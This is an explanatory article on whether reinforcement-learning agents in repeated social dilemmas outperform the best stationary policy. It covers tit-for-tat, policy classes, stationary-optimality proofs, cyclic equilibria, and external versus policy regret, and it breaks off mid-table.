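# Do learning agents cooperate better than the best stationary policy in social dilemmas?

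## Repeated social dilemmas and learning agents

Researchers study whether a learning agent, a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error, can earn more in a social dilemma than the best unchanging behaviour would have, and whether it does so by cooperating. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by being selfish, yet all do worse if all are selfish than if all cooperate. Overfishing is an example, because each boat profits from a bigger catch but every boat loses when the stock collapses. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) reported that a learning algorithm earned about one per cent more than the best fixed action in five simulated social dilemmas. The meaning of such a margin depends on which unchanging behaviours the algorithm is compared with and how the other players respond to them. Both points are easiest to see in games small enough to work out by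 hand.

### Two small games

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

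| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection gives a higher payoff either way, so it dominates cooperation. The column player faces the same payoffs, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating.

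Players here have two motives to defect, greed, since 5 is more than 3, and fear, since 1 is more than 0. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) uses a wider definition of a dilemma that also covers games with only one of these motives, such as Chicken, which has only greed, and the Stag Hunt, which has only fear. For the prisoner's dilemma, many authors also require that mutual cooperation pay more than taking turns at exploiting each other. The payoffs above meet this condition, because a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

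The public goods game extends the problem to groups. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran with human subjects, each of four players receives 20 tokens and puts any number of them into a common project. The project pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it, whoever put it there. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ tokens, the player's income for the round is

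income of *i* = 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom experiment for economics students, uses the same numbers. When each player contributes either everything or nothing, the incomes are as follows.

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Income of each contributor | Income of each non-contributor |
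|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player who stops contributing gains 12 tokens whatever the others do, but if all four players stop, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of 32. Players can also cooperate partially, for example by contributing 7 or 13 tokens.

Fehr and Gächter's subjects knew they would play ten rounds. By the last round, between 53 and 75 per cent contributed nothing. When subjects could pay to reduce the income of free riders, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the endowment.

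### Nash equilibrium as a yardstick

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player gets 1. In the public goods game, it is for everyone to contribute nothing, where each player gets 20.

Researchers often compare learning agents with the equilibrium payoff, which is easy to beat in a social dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 1 a round at equilibrium and 3 if both cooperate, an agent that averages 1.5 beats the equilibrium by 50%. But it scores only half of what two players get by always cooperating, which requires no learning. The best fixed action is therefore the more demanding comparison, since no pair of strategies can give both players more than 3 a round.

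### What repetition changes

When the same players meet repeatedly, a player can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. The simplest strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30, while one who always defects earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). Against an opponent who always defects, constant cooperation earns 0 and constant defection earns 10. The best fixed action therefore depends on the opponent as well as the game.

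To go further takes some vocabulary from machine learning. An episode is one run of the game from its first round to its last. A co-player is any other agent in the game, whether it learns or not. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it can tell apart, and it may give odds instead of a definite action. (Policies that never change come in several kinds, and a fixed action is only the simplest.) The return is the total reward that an agent collects over an episode, or the average per round when play has no end. Many researchers also discount, which means that they multiply each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1:

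return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a payoff of 3 that arrives ten rounds from now counts for about 1.05. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends after the current step, so a γ of 0.9 describes a game with a one-in-ten chance of stopping after every round.

The discount factor γ determines whether cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat. Always cooperating returns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − γ). Always defecting returns 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which is less than this when γ is above one half. Alternating between defection and cooperation returns 5, then 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, then 5 again, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²). This is less than the return from always cooperating only when γ is above two thirds. When γ is at least two thirds, no policy does better against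 tit-for-tat than cooperating in every round.

Selfish players have no reason to cooperate when everyone knows which round is last. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so they defect there. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, however, that people play long games of fixed length much as they play games with an uncertain end, except in the final few rounds.

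Tit-for-tat became famous through Robert Axelrod, who in the early 1980s invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second tournament whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod credited four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily work out what it is doing. It is not the best strategy in general, however. Constant defection would win against opponents who ignore the past. If every opponent starts by cooperating and never forgives a defection, no strategy does better than constant cooperation. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round, less than two players who always cooperate.

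Repetition also creates more equilibria. The folk theorem implies that for any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, some Nash equilibrium has the players cooperating in that fraction. Fatima and colleagues count this as a loss of predictive power, because the theory does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. A repeated dilemma therefore has no single equilibrium payoff to use as a benchmark. Mutual defection in every round gives the lowest equilibrium payoff, because a player can always secure at least 1 per round by defecting.

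### How a reinforcement learner improves

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent improves its policy from rewards alone. The agent begins with a more or less random policy, plays, and keeps a record of what it saw, what it did and what return followed. In the policy-gradient method, which the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) sets out, the policy is a function with adjustable numbers θ, usually the weights of a neural network. After each episode the method changes them by the rule

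θ ← θ + α · *G* · ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*, θ).

Here π(*a* | *s*, θ) is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *G* is the return that followed, and α sets the step size. The gradient term ∇ is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. A positive return moves θ in that direction, with larger returns moving it further, and a negative return moves it the opposite way. Over thousands of episodes, the agent comes to choose mostly actions with high returns.

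A second approach, Q-learning, estimates the return from each action in each situation and updates these estimates after every step. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random because it can't learn the value of an action it never tries.

Neither method contains any notion of cooperation. If the co-player chooses its move by coin toss each round, cooperation earns 1.5 on average and defection earns 3, so the learner gradually shifts towards defection. Against tit-for-tat, the same learner can shift towards cooperation, but only if its return gives enough weight to later rounds. When γ is zero, the return includes only the current payoff, and the learner learns to defect against tit-for-tat too.

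### Fixed co-players, other learners and copies

If the co-player's policy never changes, the learner can treat it as part of the environment. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of agents for the strategy game StarCraft II, relies on this to apply ordinary single-agent methods once the training program has picked an opponent. The highest return that any policy could earn is then well defined, and a researcher can compare the learner's return with it.

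That quantity changes over time when a second agent is also learning. For example, one agent may discover that defecting against a cooperative partner gives it a payoff of 5. The partner, now getting 0, learns to defect as well, and both payoffs fall to 1. Most early experiments used independent learners, which each treat the other agent as a changing part of the environment. Fatima and colleagues call this change the key challenge of learning among several agents, and they argue that a social dilemma makes it harder. A player may try to influence what another learns by rewarding and punishing its moves, but any one player's effect is hard to detect in a large group.

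The third arrangement is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 learned this way. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80 per cent of its training games against its current version and 20 per cent against older ones, so that it would not forget how to play against opponents it had already learned to beat.

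Self-play scores need careful interpretation in a social dilemma because they don't show how a policy does against one that exploits it. Two identical deterministic policies make the same move in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so each scores 3 when they cooperate and 1 when they defect, and neither ever exploits the other. A policy that always cooperates scores 3 per round against its copy, the highest possible score in self-play, but 0 against a defector.

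### Sequential social dilemmas

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) argued that cooperation in real dilemmas takes many steps and is a property of a whole policy. Researchers had for decades treated it as a single move. The team built two grid-world games to study it. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a delay. Each player also has a beam, and two hits remove the rival from play for a while. A hit earns nothing directly, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture pays more when both are close by.

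Leibo and colleagues classified policies by measuring behaviour, such as how often an agent used its beam, because neither game has a single action that means "cooperate". Policies below one threshold counted as cooperative and those above a higher threshold counted as defecting. Some fell in between and counted as neither. They then matched trained cooperators and defectors in every combination and averaged the returns to get a two-by-two table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. A game qualifies as a sequential social dilemma if at least one such table has the payoff ordering of a social dilemma. In Gathering, most of the tables that qualified were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts, depending on the settings.

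The agents were independent Q-learners that played 1,000-step episodes. In Gathering, they became aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and stayed fairly peaceful when apples were plentiful. Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more readily in both games, although the arithmetic for tit-for-tat suggests they would defect less. The likely reason in Gathering is that an agent benefits from removing a rival only later, when it can collect apples without competition.

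The size of the neural network also affected how often agents defected. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering, where the difficult skill is aiming a beam at a moving rival, and less in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is hunting together. An agent may therefore cooperate because cooperation was easier to learn, rather than because it found that cooperation earns more reward.

A fixed action is also a poor baseline in these games, although "always cooperate" is a strong one in the prisoner's dilemma. Gathering has eight actions, such as stepping forward or turning left, and an agent that repeats any one of them for 1,000 steps will collect very few apples. Almost any trained agent would beat that, so a fair baseline has to be a policy that responds to what it observes.

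## What a stationary policy is and what can beat it

How hard the best stationary policy is to beat depends on what the policies compared with it can react to. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a policy, in its most general form, as a map from the whole history of states and actions to probabilities over the next action. Restricting what a policy can use gives a smaller class of policies, whose best return may be lower.

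### Policy classes from weakest to strongest

| Class | What the action may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed action shared by all | Nothing | Everyone always cooperates |
| A fixed action for each player | Which player it is | One player always cooperates, the other always defects |
| A fixed random mix | A coin toss with constant odds | Cooperate with probability 0.75 in every round |
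| A feedback rule | The current state or the last few rounds | Tit-for-tat |
| A rule with a clock | The round number as well | Tit-for-tat, but always defect in the last round |

Every class except the last is stationary, because the same situation always leads to the same action or the same odds. Each class also contains the ones above it if each player can have its own mix. A mix shared by all players can't reproduce a pair in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects. A schedule, such as "cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones", depends only on the round number.

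Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, write a rule that looks back one round as four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only the other player defected, after only the player itself defected, and after both defected. Constant cooperation is (1, 1, 1, 1), cooperating with probability 0.75 every round is (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). A separate probability covers the first round. If every probability is 0 or 1, there are 16 such vectors, compared with only two fixed actions. For rules that look back two rounds, there are 65,536.

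Tit-for-tat is therefore a stationary policy even though it reacts to every move. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, call it non-stationary because the state in their games doesn't include past moves. Once the state includes the previous round, tit-for-tat depends on the state alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that beats every fixed action has beaten only two policies, always cooperating and always defecting, and may still do worse than one of the many rules that react to earlier moves.

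### When no policy can beat the best stationary one

A Markov decision process models a single agent in a changing environment. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent sees the state, play never ends, and the discount factor γ is below 1.

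In any such process, some deterministic stationary policy earns at least as much from every starting state as any other policy, including those that use the clock, the whole history or random choices. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* give the intuition that the problem looks the same from round two onwards as it does from round one onwards, so a rule that is best now is still best later.

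*The Fundamental Theorem*, another set of lecture notes, first proves that a policy can't earn a higher return by using history. For any policy and starting state, the proof adds up the discounted probability, over all rounds, that the agent is in state *s* and does action *a*. Multiplying these totals by the rewards gives the return, so two policies with the same totals earn the same. The proof then constructs a policy that looks only at the current state and chooses each action there in proportion to its total. Some algebra shows that this policy has the same totals as the original, and therefore the same return.

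The proof then finds one policy that is best from every state. If *v*(*s*) is the highest possible return from state *s*, it satisfies the Bellman equation

*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × the expected value of *v* at the next state ].

An agent needs to know only the current state to choose a maximising action. If it starts in state *s*, chooses this way for *n* rounds and then receives *v* of the state it has reached, its total is exactly *v*(*s*). As *n* grows, discounting makes that final reward negligible, so choosing this way forever also gives a total of *v*(*s*).

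A repeated game reduces to a Markov decision process for one agent when the others follow fixed strategies with limited memory. If the co-players look back at most *k* rounds, the state is the record of the last *k* rounds, plus anything else that changes, such as a fish stock. The co-players' action probabilities and the rules of the game determine the probability of each next state. Two players with two actions and one round of memory produce four states, while four players who look back two rounds produce 256. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, note the same reduction for Markov games, the multi-player version of these processes, when the opponent's policy never responds to the learner's.

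Tit-for-tat makes a small example, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from before and γ = 0.6. There are two states that matter, because tit-for-tat is about to either cooperate (C) or defect (D). The Bellman equations are

*v*(C) = max { 3 + 0.6 *v*(C), 5 + 0.6 *v*(D) }

*v*(D) = max { 0.6 *v*(C), 1 + 0.6 *v*(D) }.

In each expression, the first term is the result of cooperating and the second is the result of defecting. The solution is *v*(C) = 7.81 and *v*(D) = 4.69, and the best policy is to alternate, defecting when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperating when it is about to defect.

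| Best policy against tit-for-tat, γ = 0.6 | Return |
|---|---|
| Fixed action (always cooperate) | 7.50 |
| Fixed random mix (cooperate with probability 5/6) | 7.54 |
| Feedback rule (alternate, starting with defection) | 7.81 |
| Rule with a clock | 7.81 |

A learner that discovers alternation earns 4 per cent more than the best fixed action, and exactly as much as the best stationary policy. The extra return doesn't come from better cooperation, since the tit-for-tat player's return falls from 7.50 to 4.69 when the learner alternates.

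### Longer memory against a short-memory opponent

The theorem concerns the best policy against a fixed co-player. Press and Dyson proved a related result about every policy. If player X remembers only the previous round and player Y remembers many more, then for any strategy Y uses, Y has another that depends only on the previous round and gives both players the same long-run scores.

The proof divides the past into recent history, which both players remember, and older history, which only Y remembers. X's next move depends only on recent history. Y's odds of making each move may also depend on older history, but averaging them over the older histories that occur with a given recent history gives odds that depend only on recent history. These odds produce the same frequency of each pair of moves, so X can't distinguish Y's extra memory from chance.

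The result holds only if the players repeat the same game indefinitely, the scores are long-run averages, and X's strategy ignores the older history. Finding the equivalent short rule also requires Y to know how often each history occurs, and *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out that Y doesn't know this before the game begins. Memory can therefore help a learner find a good one-round rule, even if the learner no longer needs the memory afterward.

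*Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi, 2019) reports that against several opponents, optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform strategies that remember only one round. This is likely because a longer record helps a player tell which opponent it has met.

Press and Dyson's best-known discovery was a class of one-round strategies that restrict the scores an opponent can reach. Let X's four probabilities be *p*₁ to *p*₄, and consider the numbers

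(*p*₁ − 1, *p*₂ − 1, *p*₃, *p*₄).

These are the differences between X's chance of cooperating in the next round and what X did in the last one (1 for cooperation and 0 for defection). Over a long game they average to zero, since X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Suppose X chooses the probabilities so that in each of the four outcomes the number equals *a* times X's payoff plus *b* times Y's payoff plus a constant *c*. Then the average scores *s*X and *s*Y must satisfy

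*a* *s*X + *b* *s*Y + *c* = 0,

whatever Y does. A strategy with this property is a zero-determinant strategy, after a determinant that vanishes in the original proof. For tit-for-tat the four numbers are (0, −1, 1, 0), exactly one fifth of X's payoff minus Y's payoff in each outcome. Tit-for-tat therefore forces the two long-run scores to be equal.

X can also fix Y's score. If X plays the strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), Y averages 2 per round whatever Y does. For example, if Y always defects, X cooperates a quarter of the time, which gives Y 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates two thirds of the time, and Y again gets 2. A learner playing as Y can't beat any benchmark here, because all policies earn the same.

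An extortionate strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that gives X a larger share of the gains above the mutual-defection payoff. One of Press and Dyson's examples, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), makes X's gain three times Y's. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which gives Y about 1.91 and X about 3.73. Since this fixed action is the best policy of any kind, a learner can at most equal it.

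### Taking turns

Agents can beat the best stationary policy by a wide margin when the benchmark class of policies is too small. For example, a prisoner's dilemma could give a lone defector 8, a lone cooperator 0, two cooperators 3 each and two defectors 1 each. Defection still dominates, but the game breaks the common requirement that mutual cooperation yield more than taking turns exploiting each other, because a pair receives 8 in total when one player exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate.

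If both players independently cooperate with probability *q*, each averages

3*q*² + 8*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² = 1 + 6*q* − 4*q*².

This is highest at *q* = 0.75, where it equals 3.25. The players do even better if exactly one of them cooperates in each round.

| How the pair plays | Player 1 | Player 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate with probability 0.75 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
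| Player 1 always cooperates, player 2 always defects | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| They alternate | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Alternation beats the best shared fixed action by 33 per cent and the best shared mix by 23 per cent. It only matches the best pair of separate fixed actions on average payoff, and no other way of playing can do better, because 8 is the largest total available in a round. A measure that takes account of equality would separate the two, since alternation pays each player an average of 4 per round and the fixed pair pays all 8 to one player.

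The unequal arrangement is also unstable among selfish players, because the permanent cooperator could get at least 1 per round by defecting. Alternation can survive if the players threaten to defect forever after any breach. A player whose turn it is to cooperate expects 8γ/(1 − γ²) from continuing and 1/(1 − γ) from defecting, so continuing is better when γ is above 1/7. With the same threat, constant mutual cooperation requires γ to be at least 5/7. In this game, alternation therefore gives a higher average payoff than constant mutual cooperation and can be sustained at lower values of γ.

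Players can alternate without tracking the round number. Suppose both follow the one-round rule (1/2, 0, 1, 1/2) and toss a coin in the first round. They keep tossing coins until exactly one of them cooperates, and from then on each player does the opposite of its own last move. Over 100 rounds they average about 3.98. Two tit-for-tat players fall into the same pattern after a single accidental defection, which in this game raises their average from 3 to 4. An experimenter who compared them only with constant cooperation might attribute this gain to skill rather than to the accident.

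### Hidden states and a known last round

The stationary-optimality theorem requires the agent to see the whole state. In a social dilemma, the agent may not see how many fish are left, what a co-player did, or how far a co-player has got in a private plan. Letting the policy depend on the time step can then help, as an example in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) shows.

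Their agent starts at position 1 on a line and has two actions, 0 and 1. The correct action is 0 at positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gap growing by one each time. At every other position, the correct action is 1. A correct action earns 1 point and moves the agent forward one position. A wrong action loses 1 point and sends the agent back to the start. The agent sees only whether its position is odd or even.

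With γ = 0.9, the best deterministic stationary policy based on this observation always chooses 0. It makes a mistake at position 3, goes back to the start and repeats, for a return of 4.02. Randomising makes a negligible difference. Sinha and colleagues then searched for the best policies that repeat after a set number of rounds.

| Rounds before the policy repeats | Best return |
|---|---|
| 1 (stationary) | 4.02 |
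| 2 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 7.48 |
| 4 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.81 |
| 9 | 9.61 |

A four-round cycle does worse than a three-round cycle because it can't reproduce the shorter one. A schedule that lists the correct action for each round earns the maximum of 10 without observing anything, which is about two and a half times as much as the stationary policy earns.

Hidden states can also make randomness useful. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example in which an agent that observes nothing does best by choosing one of its two actions with a probability of about 0.39, and earns less if it always takes the same action.

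Sinha and Mahajan give a sufficient condition for a stationary policy to be optimal when the agent keeps only a summary of its history. The summary must predict both the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. A window of recent observations, a common input for neural networks, does not always meet this condition. A fair comparison therefore gives the learner and the benchmark policy the same information. Otherwise, the learner's advantage may come from a longer memory or access to the round number.

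A known last round causes a similar problem, even when the agent sees everything else. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32, compared with 30 for constant cooperation. No deterministic rule based only on the previous round earns more than 30. A rule based on the previous nine rounds could earn 32, because it can defect only after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. In a 100-round game, defecting in the last round adds 2 points to 300, or 0.7 per cent, so a small gain over the best stationary policy may come entirely from the last round.

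Grand-Clément describes a standard way to restore the theorem in games of fixed length, which is to treat the same situation in different rounds as different states. A policy that depends on the round number in the original game is then stationary in the enlarged one. Two researchers who agree about a learner's return can therefore disagree about whether the learner beat the best stationary policy, because only one of them included the round number in the state.

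### Games in which the players cycle

The theorem also does not apply when co-players learn, because the probabilities of their moves then change in response to the learner. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) names adaptive opponents and partial observation as the two features that take such problems beyond an ordinary Markov decision process.

Cycling may matter even when every player already plays a best response to the others. Zinkevich and colleagues studied general-sum Markov games, in which the players' payoffs need not sum to zero. One of their examples has two states, and in each state only one player has a choice. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

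| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Player 1 | 1, 0 and stay in A | 0, 3 and go to B |
| B | Player 2 | 3, 1 and stay in B | 0, 0 and go to A |

The discount factor is 3/4. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send, because sending returns 9 and keeping returns 4. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send too. Player 1 then does better by keeping, which makes player 2 prefer to keep, and player 1 then prefers to send again. So no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

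Zinkevich and colleagues proposed cyclic equilibria as an alternative, in which the players rotate through a fixed list of stationary policies and no player can gain by deviating at any stage. The rotation depends only on time, not on what the players do. Zinkevich and colleagues found the list using value iteration, which starts from guessed values for the states, has each player choose the best action given those values, updates the values, and repeats.

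Applying this procedure by hand to the two-state game produces a cycle of five policies. Player 1's return from state A is between 5.2 and 6.8, depending on the stage of the cycle, compared with 4 in the stationary equilibrium. Player 2's return from state B is between 4.3 and 4.7, also compared with 4. The player with the choice therefore always does better than in the stationary equilibrium, although the other player does worse at some stages.

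Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games. When the players moved in turn, it reached a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99 per cent of games. When they moved simultaneously, one version of the method found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99 per cent of games. In 26 per cent of the largest of these games, none of eight versions settled on a stationary equilibrium. Because the payoffs were random, these figures don't show how often cycles arise in social dilemmas.

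*Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) presents a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic.

Learning can also produce cycles that no player intends. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes an earlier result by Kleinberg and colleagues about a family of games in which a standard model of learning never settles at the equilibrium. Play instead cycles through six outcomes, with payoffs that can be much better than at equilibrium. A group of learners can therefore average more than the equilibrium payoff while their policies are still changing, even if none of them has learned a policy that would earn as much on its own.

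## Measuring against a fixed action when other players react

The best stationary policy is hard to determine when co-players retaliate or learn, so researchers often compare a learner with the best single action instead. This comparison has two versions because the co-players would probably have moved differently if the learner had repeated one action throughout. External regret is calculated from the moves they actually made, and policy regret from the moves they would have made.

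### Two kinds of regret

Suppose a learner plays actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on over *T* rounds while its co-player makes moves *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, and *u*(*a*, *b*) is the learner's payoff in a round. With both sums running over all the rounds,

external regret = max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ).

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing *a* every time against the moves that the co-player actually made. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as an alternative:

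policy regret = max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ(*a*)) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ).

Here *b*ₜ(*a*) is the move the co-player would have made in round *t* if the learner had played *a* from the start. When the players randomise, both measures use expected payoffs. The two measures are equal if the co-player ignores the learner, for example by tossing a coin each round.

A learner has "no regret" when its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Some algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, guarantee no external regret against any opponent. Multiplicative weights gives more probability to actions that would have done well so far. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) bounds the algorithm's expected external regret over *T* rounds by √(½ *T* ln *N*), for *N* actions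 and payoffs between 0 and 1. With two actions, that is at most about 0.06 per round over 100 rounds and 0.006 over 10,000.

### One hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

Such a guarantee can be worthless when the co-player reacts. The table shows four ways of playing 100 rounds against tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The third column gives the best return a fixed action would have earned against the moves tit-for-tat actually made.

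| Learner's play | Return | Best fixed action, moves unchanged | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 250 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate 99 times, then defect | 302 | 500 | 198 | −2 |

The constant cooperator sees tit-for-tat cooperate 100 times, and defecting against those same 100 moves would score 500. But a player who actually defected in every round would score only 104, because tit-for-tat would defect from the second round onwards. Cooperating is therefore the best fixed action once tit-for-tat's reactions are counted, so the constant cooperator has no policy regret.

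The constant defector ranks first by external regret, although it earns about a third as much as the constant cooperator. Arora, Dekel and Tewari trace this to an impossible comparison, in which the learner plays different moves but the opponent still reacts to the real ones. They also point out that a learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad instead of by earning more. Constant defection does this against tit-for-tat. Once tit-for-tat is defecting in return, switching to cooperation would earn 0 instead of 1 in that round, so defection looks like the right choice.

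The first sum in the formula for policy regret is the unilateral constant benchmark, the best return one player could get from a fixed action while the co-players react to it. A learner's exceedance over this benchmark is its return minus that sum, or its policy regret with the sign reversed, so a learner beats the benchmark exactly when its policy regret is negative. To calculate this, an experimenter has to restart the game with each fixed action in the learner's place and have any co-players that learn go through their learning again. A record of the learner's own games is not enough.

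The last-round defector has negative policy regret. Over 100 rounds its return is 302, which is the most any strategy can get from tit-for-tat and 0.67 per cent more than the best fixed action gets. Yet it cooperates in one fewer round than the constant cooperator, and this lowers the tit-for-tat player's return from 300 to 297.

Varying the game's length is one way to detect this effect. A last-round defection is worth 2 points however long the game lasts, so the margin is 6.7 per cent over 10 rounds and 0.07 per cent over 1,000. A learner that gained by responding better throughout would keep roughly the same percentage margin in longer games.

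### Conflict between the two measures

No learner can keep both external regret and policy regret low against tit-for-tat. Each time the learner cooperates, its external regret rises by at least 1, because defecting would have earned 1 more if tit-for-tat defected that round and 2 more if it cooperated. To keep external regret low, the learner must therefore defect almost always, which earns about 1 per round and leaves a policy regret of about 2 per round. A learner with low policy regret has to cooperate almost always, so its external regret is about 2 per round.

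Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) state in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that some opponents with short memories make low external regret and low policy regret incompatible. In their example, a player whose last two actions were the same gets ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. A player whose last two actions differed gets 0. Repeating one action forever earns ½ per round but has an external regret of ½ per round, because external regret counts the 1 from switching and ignores the 0 that follows. The example is weaker than the theorem, because a player can avoid the conflict with the pattern A, A, B, B, which also averages ½ and has no external regret. A player can't avoid the conflict against tit-for-tat.

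The conflict disappears when both players use no-external-regret algorithms that are also stable, meaning that a change in the opponent's last few moves has little effect on what the algorithm does next. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that each player then also has low policy regret, if policy regret counts only the opponent's reactions over those last few moves. Multiplicative weights is stable, and so is EXP3, a related algorithm for players who see only the payoff of the action they chose.

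Low policy regret does not imply cooperation in this setting. Two such learners in the prisoner's dilemma both come to defect, because mutual defection is the only outcome that leaves neither player with external regret, as Loftin and colleagues note. Each then earns 1 per round and has little regret by either measure, since a few rounds of cooperation would barely change what the other does. De Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?*, had already observed that earlier algorithms of this family converge to non-cooperation in the repeated game. Their own algorithm accounts for how a player's actions affect the opponent's later behaviour and can induce cooperation.

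### What a learner can guarantee

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. The proof uses an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first move. Let *y* be the action the learner is most likely to play first. If the learner starts with *y*, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise it imposes none. With two actions, the learner starts with *y* at least half the time, so its expected loss is at least half the maximum. A player who always chose the other action would lose nothing. The learner's external regret is still zero, because nothing it does after the first round affects its payoff.

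The theorem concerns the worst case. For every learner, some opponent defeats it, but that opponent has to be matched to the learner's algorithm, and most real co-players don't punish an arbitrary first move forever.

A learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent whose behaviour depends only on the learner's last *m* actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari achieve this by making an ordinary no-regret algorithm repeat each action for a block of more than *m* rounds and giving it only the block's average payoff. The opponent's reaction to the previous block affects the first *m* rounds, and after that the payoffs are what the learner would earn by always playing that action.

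Tit-for-tat, for which *m* is 1, shows why this works. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Learner's choice | After cooperating | After defecting |
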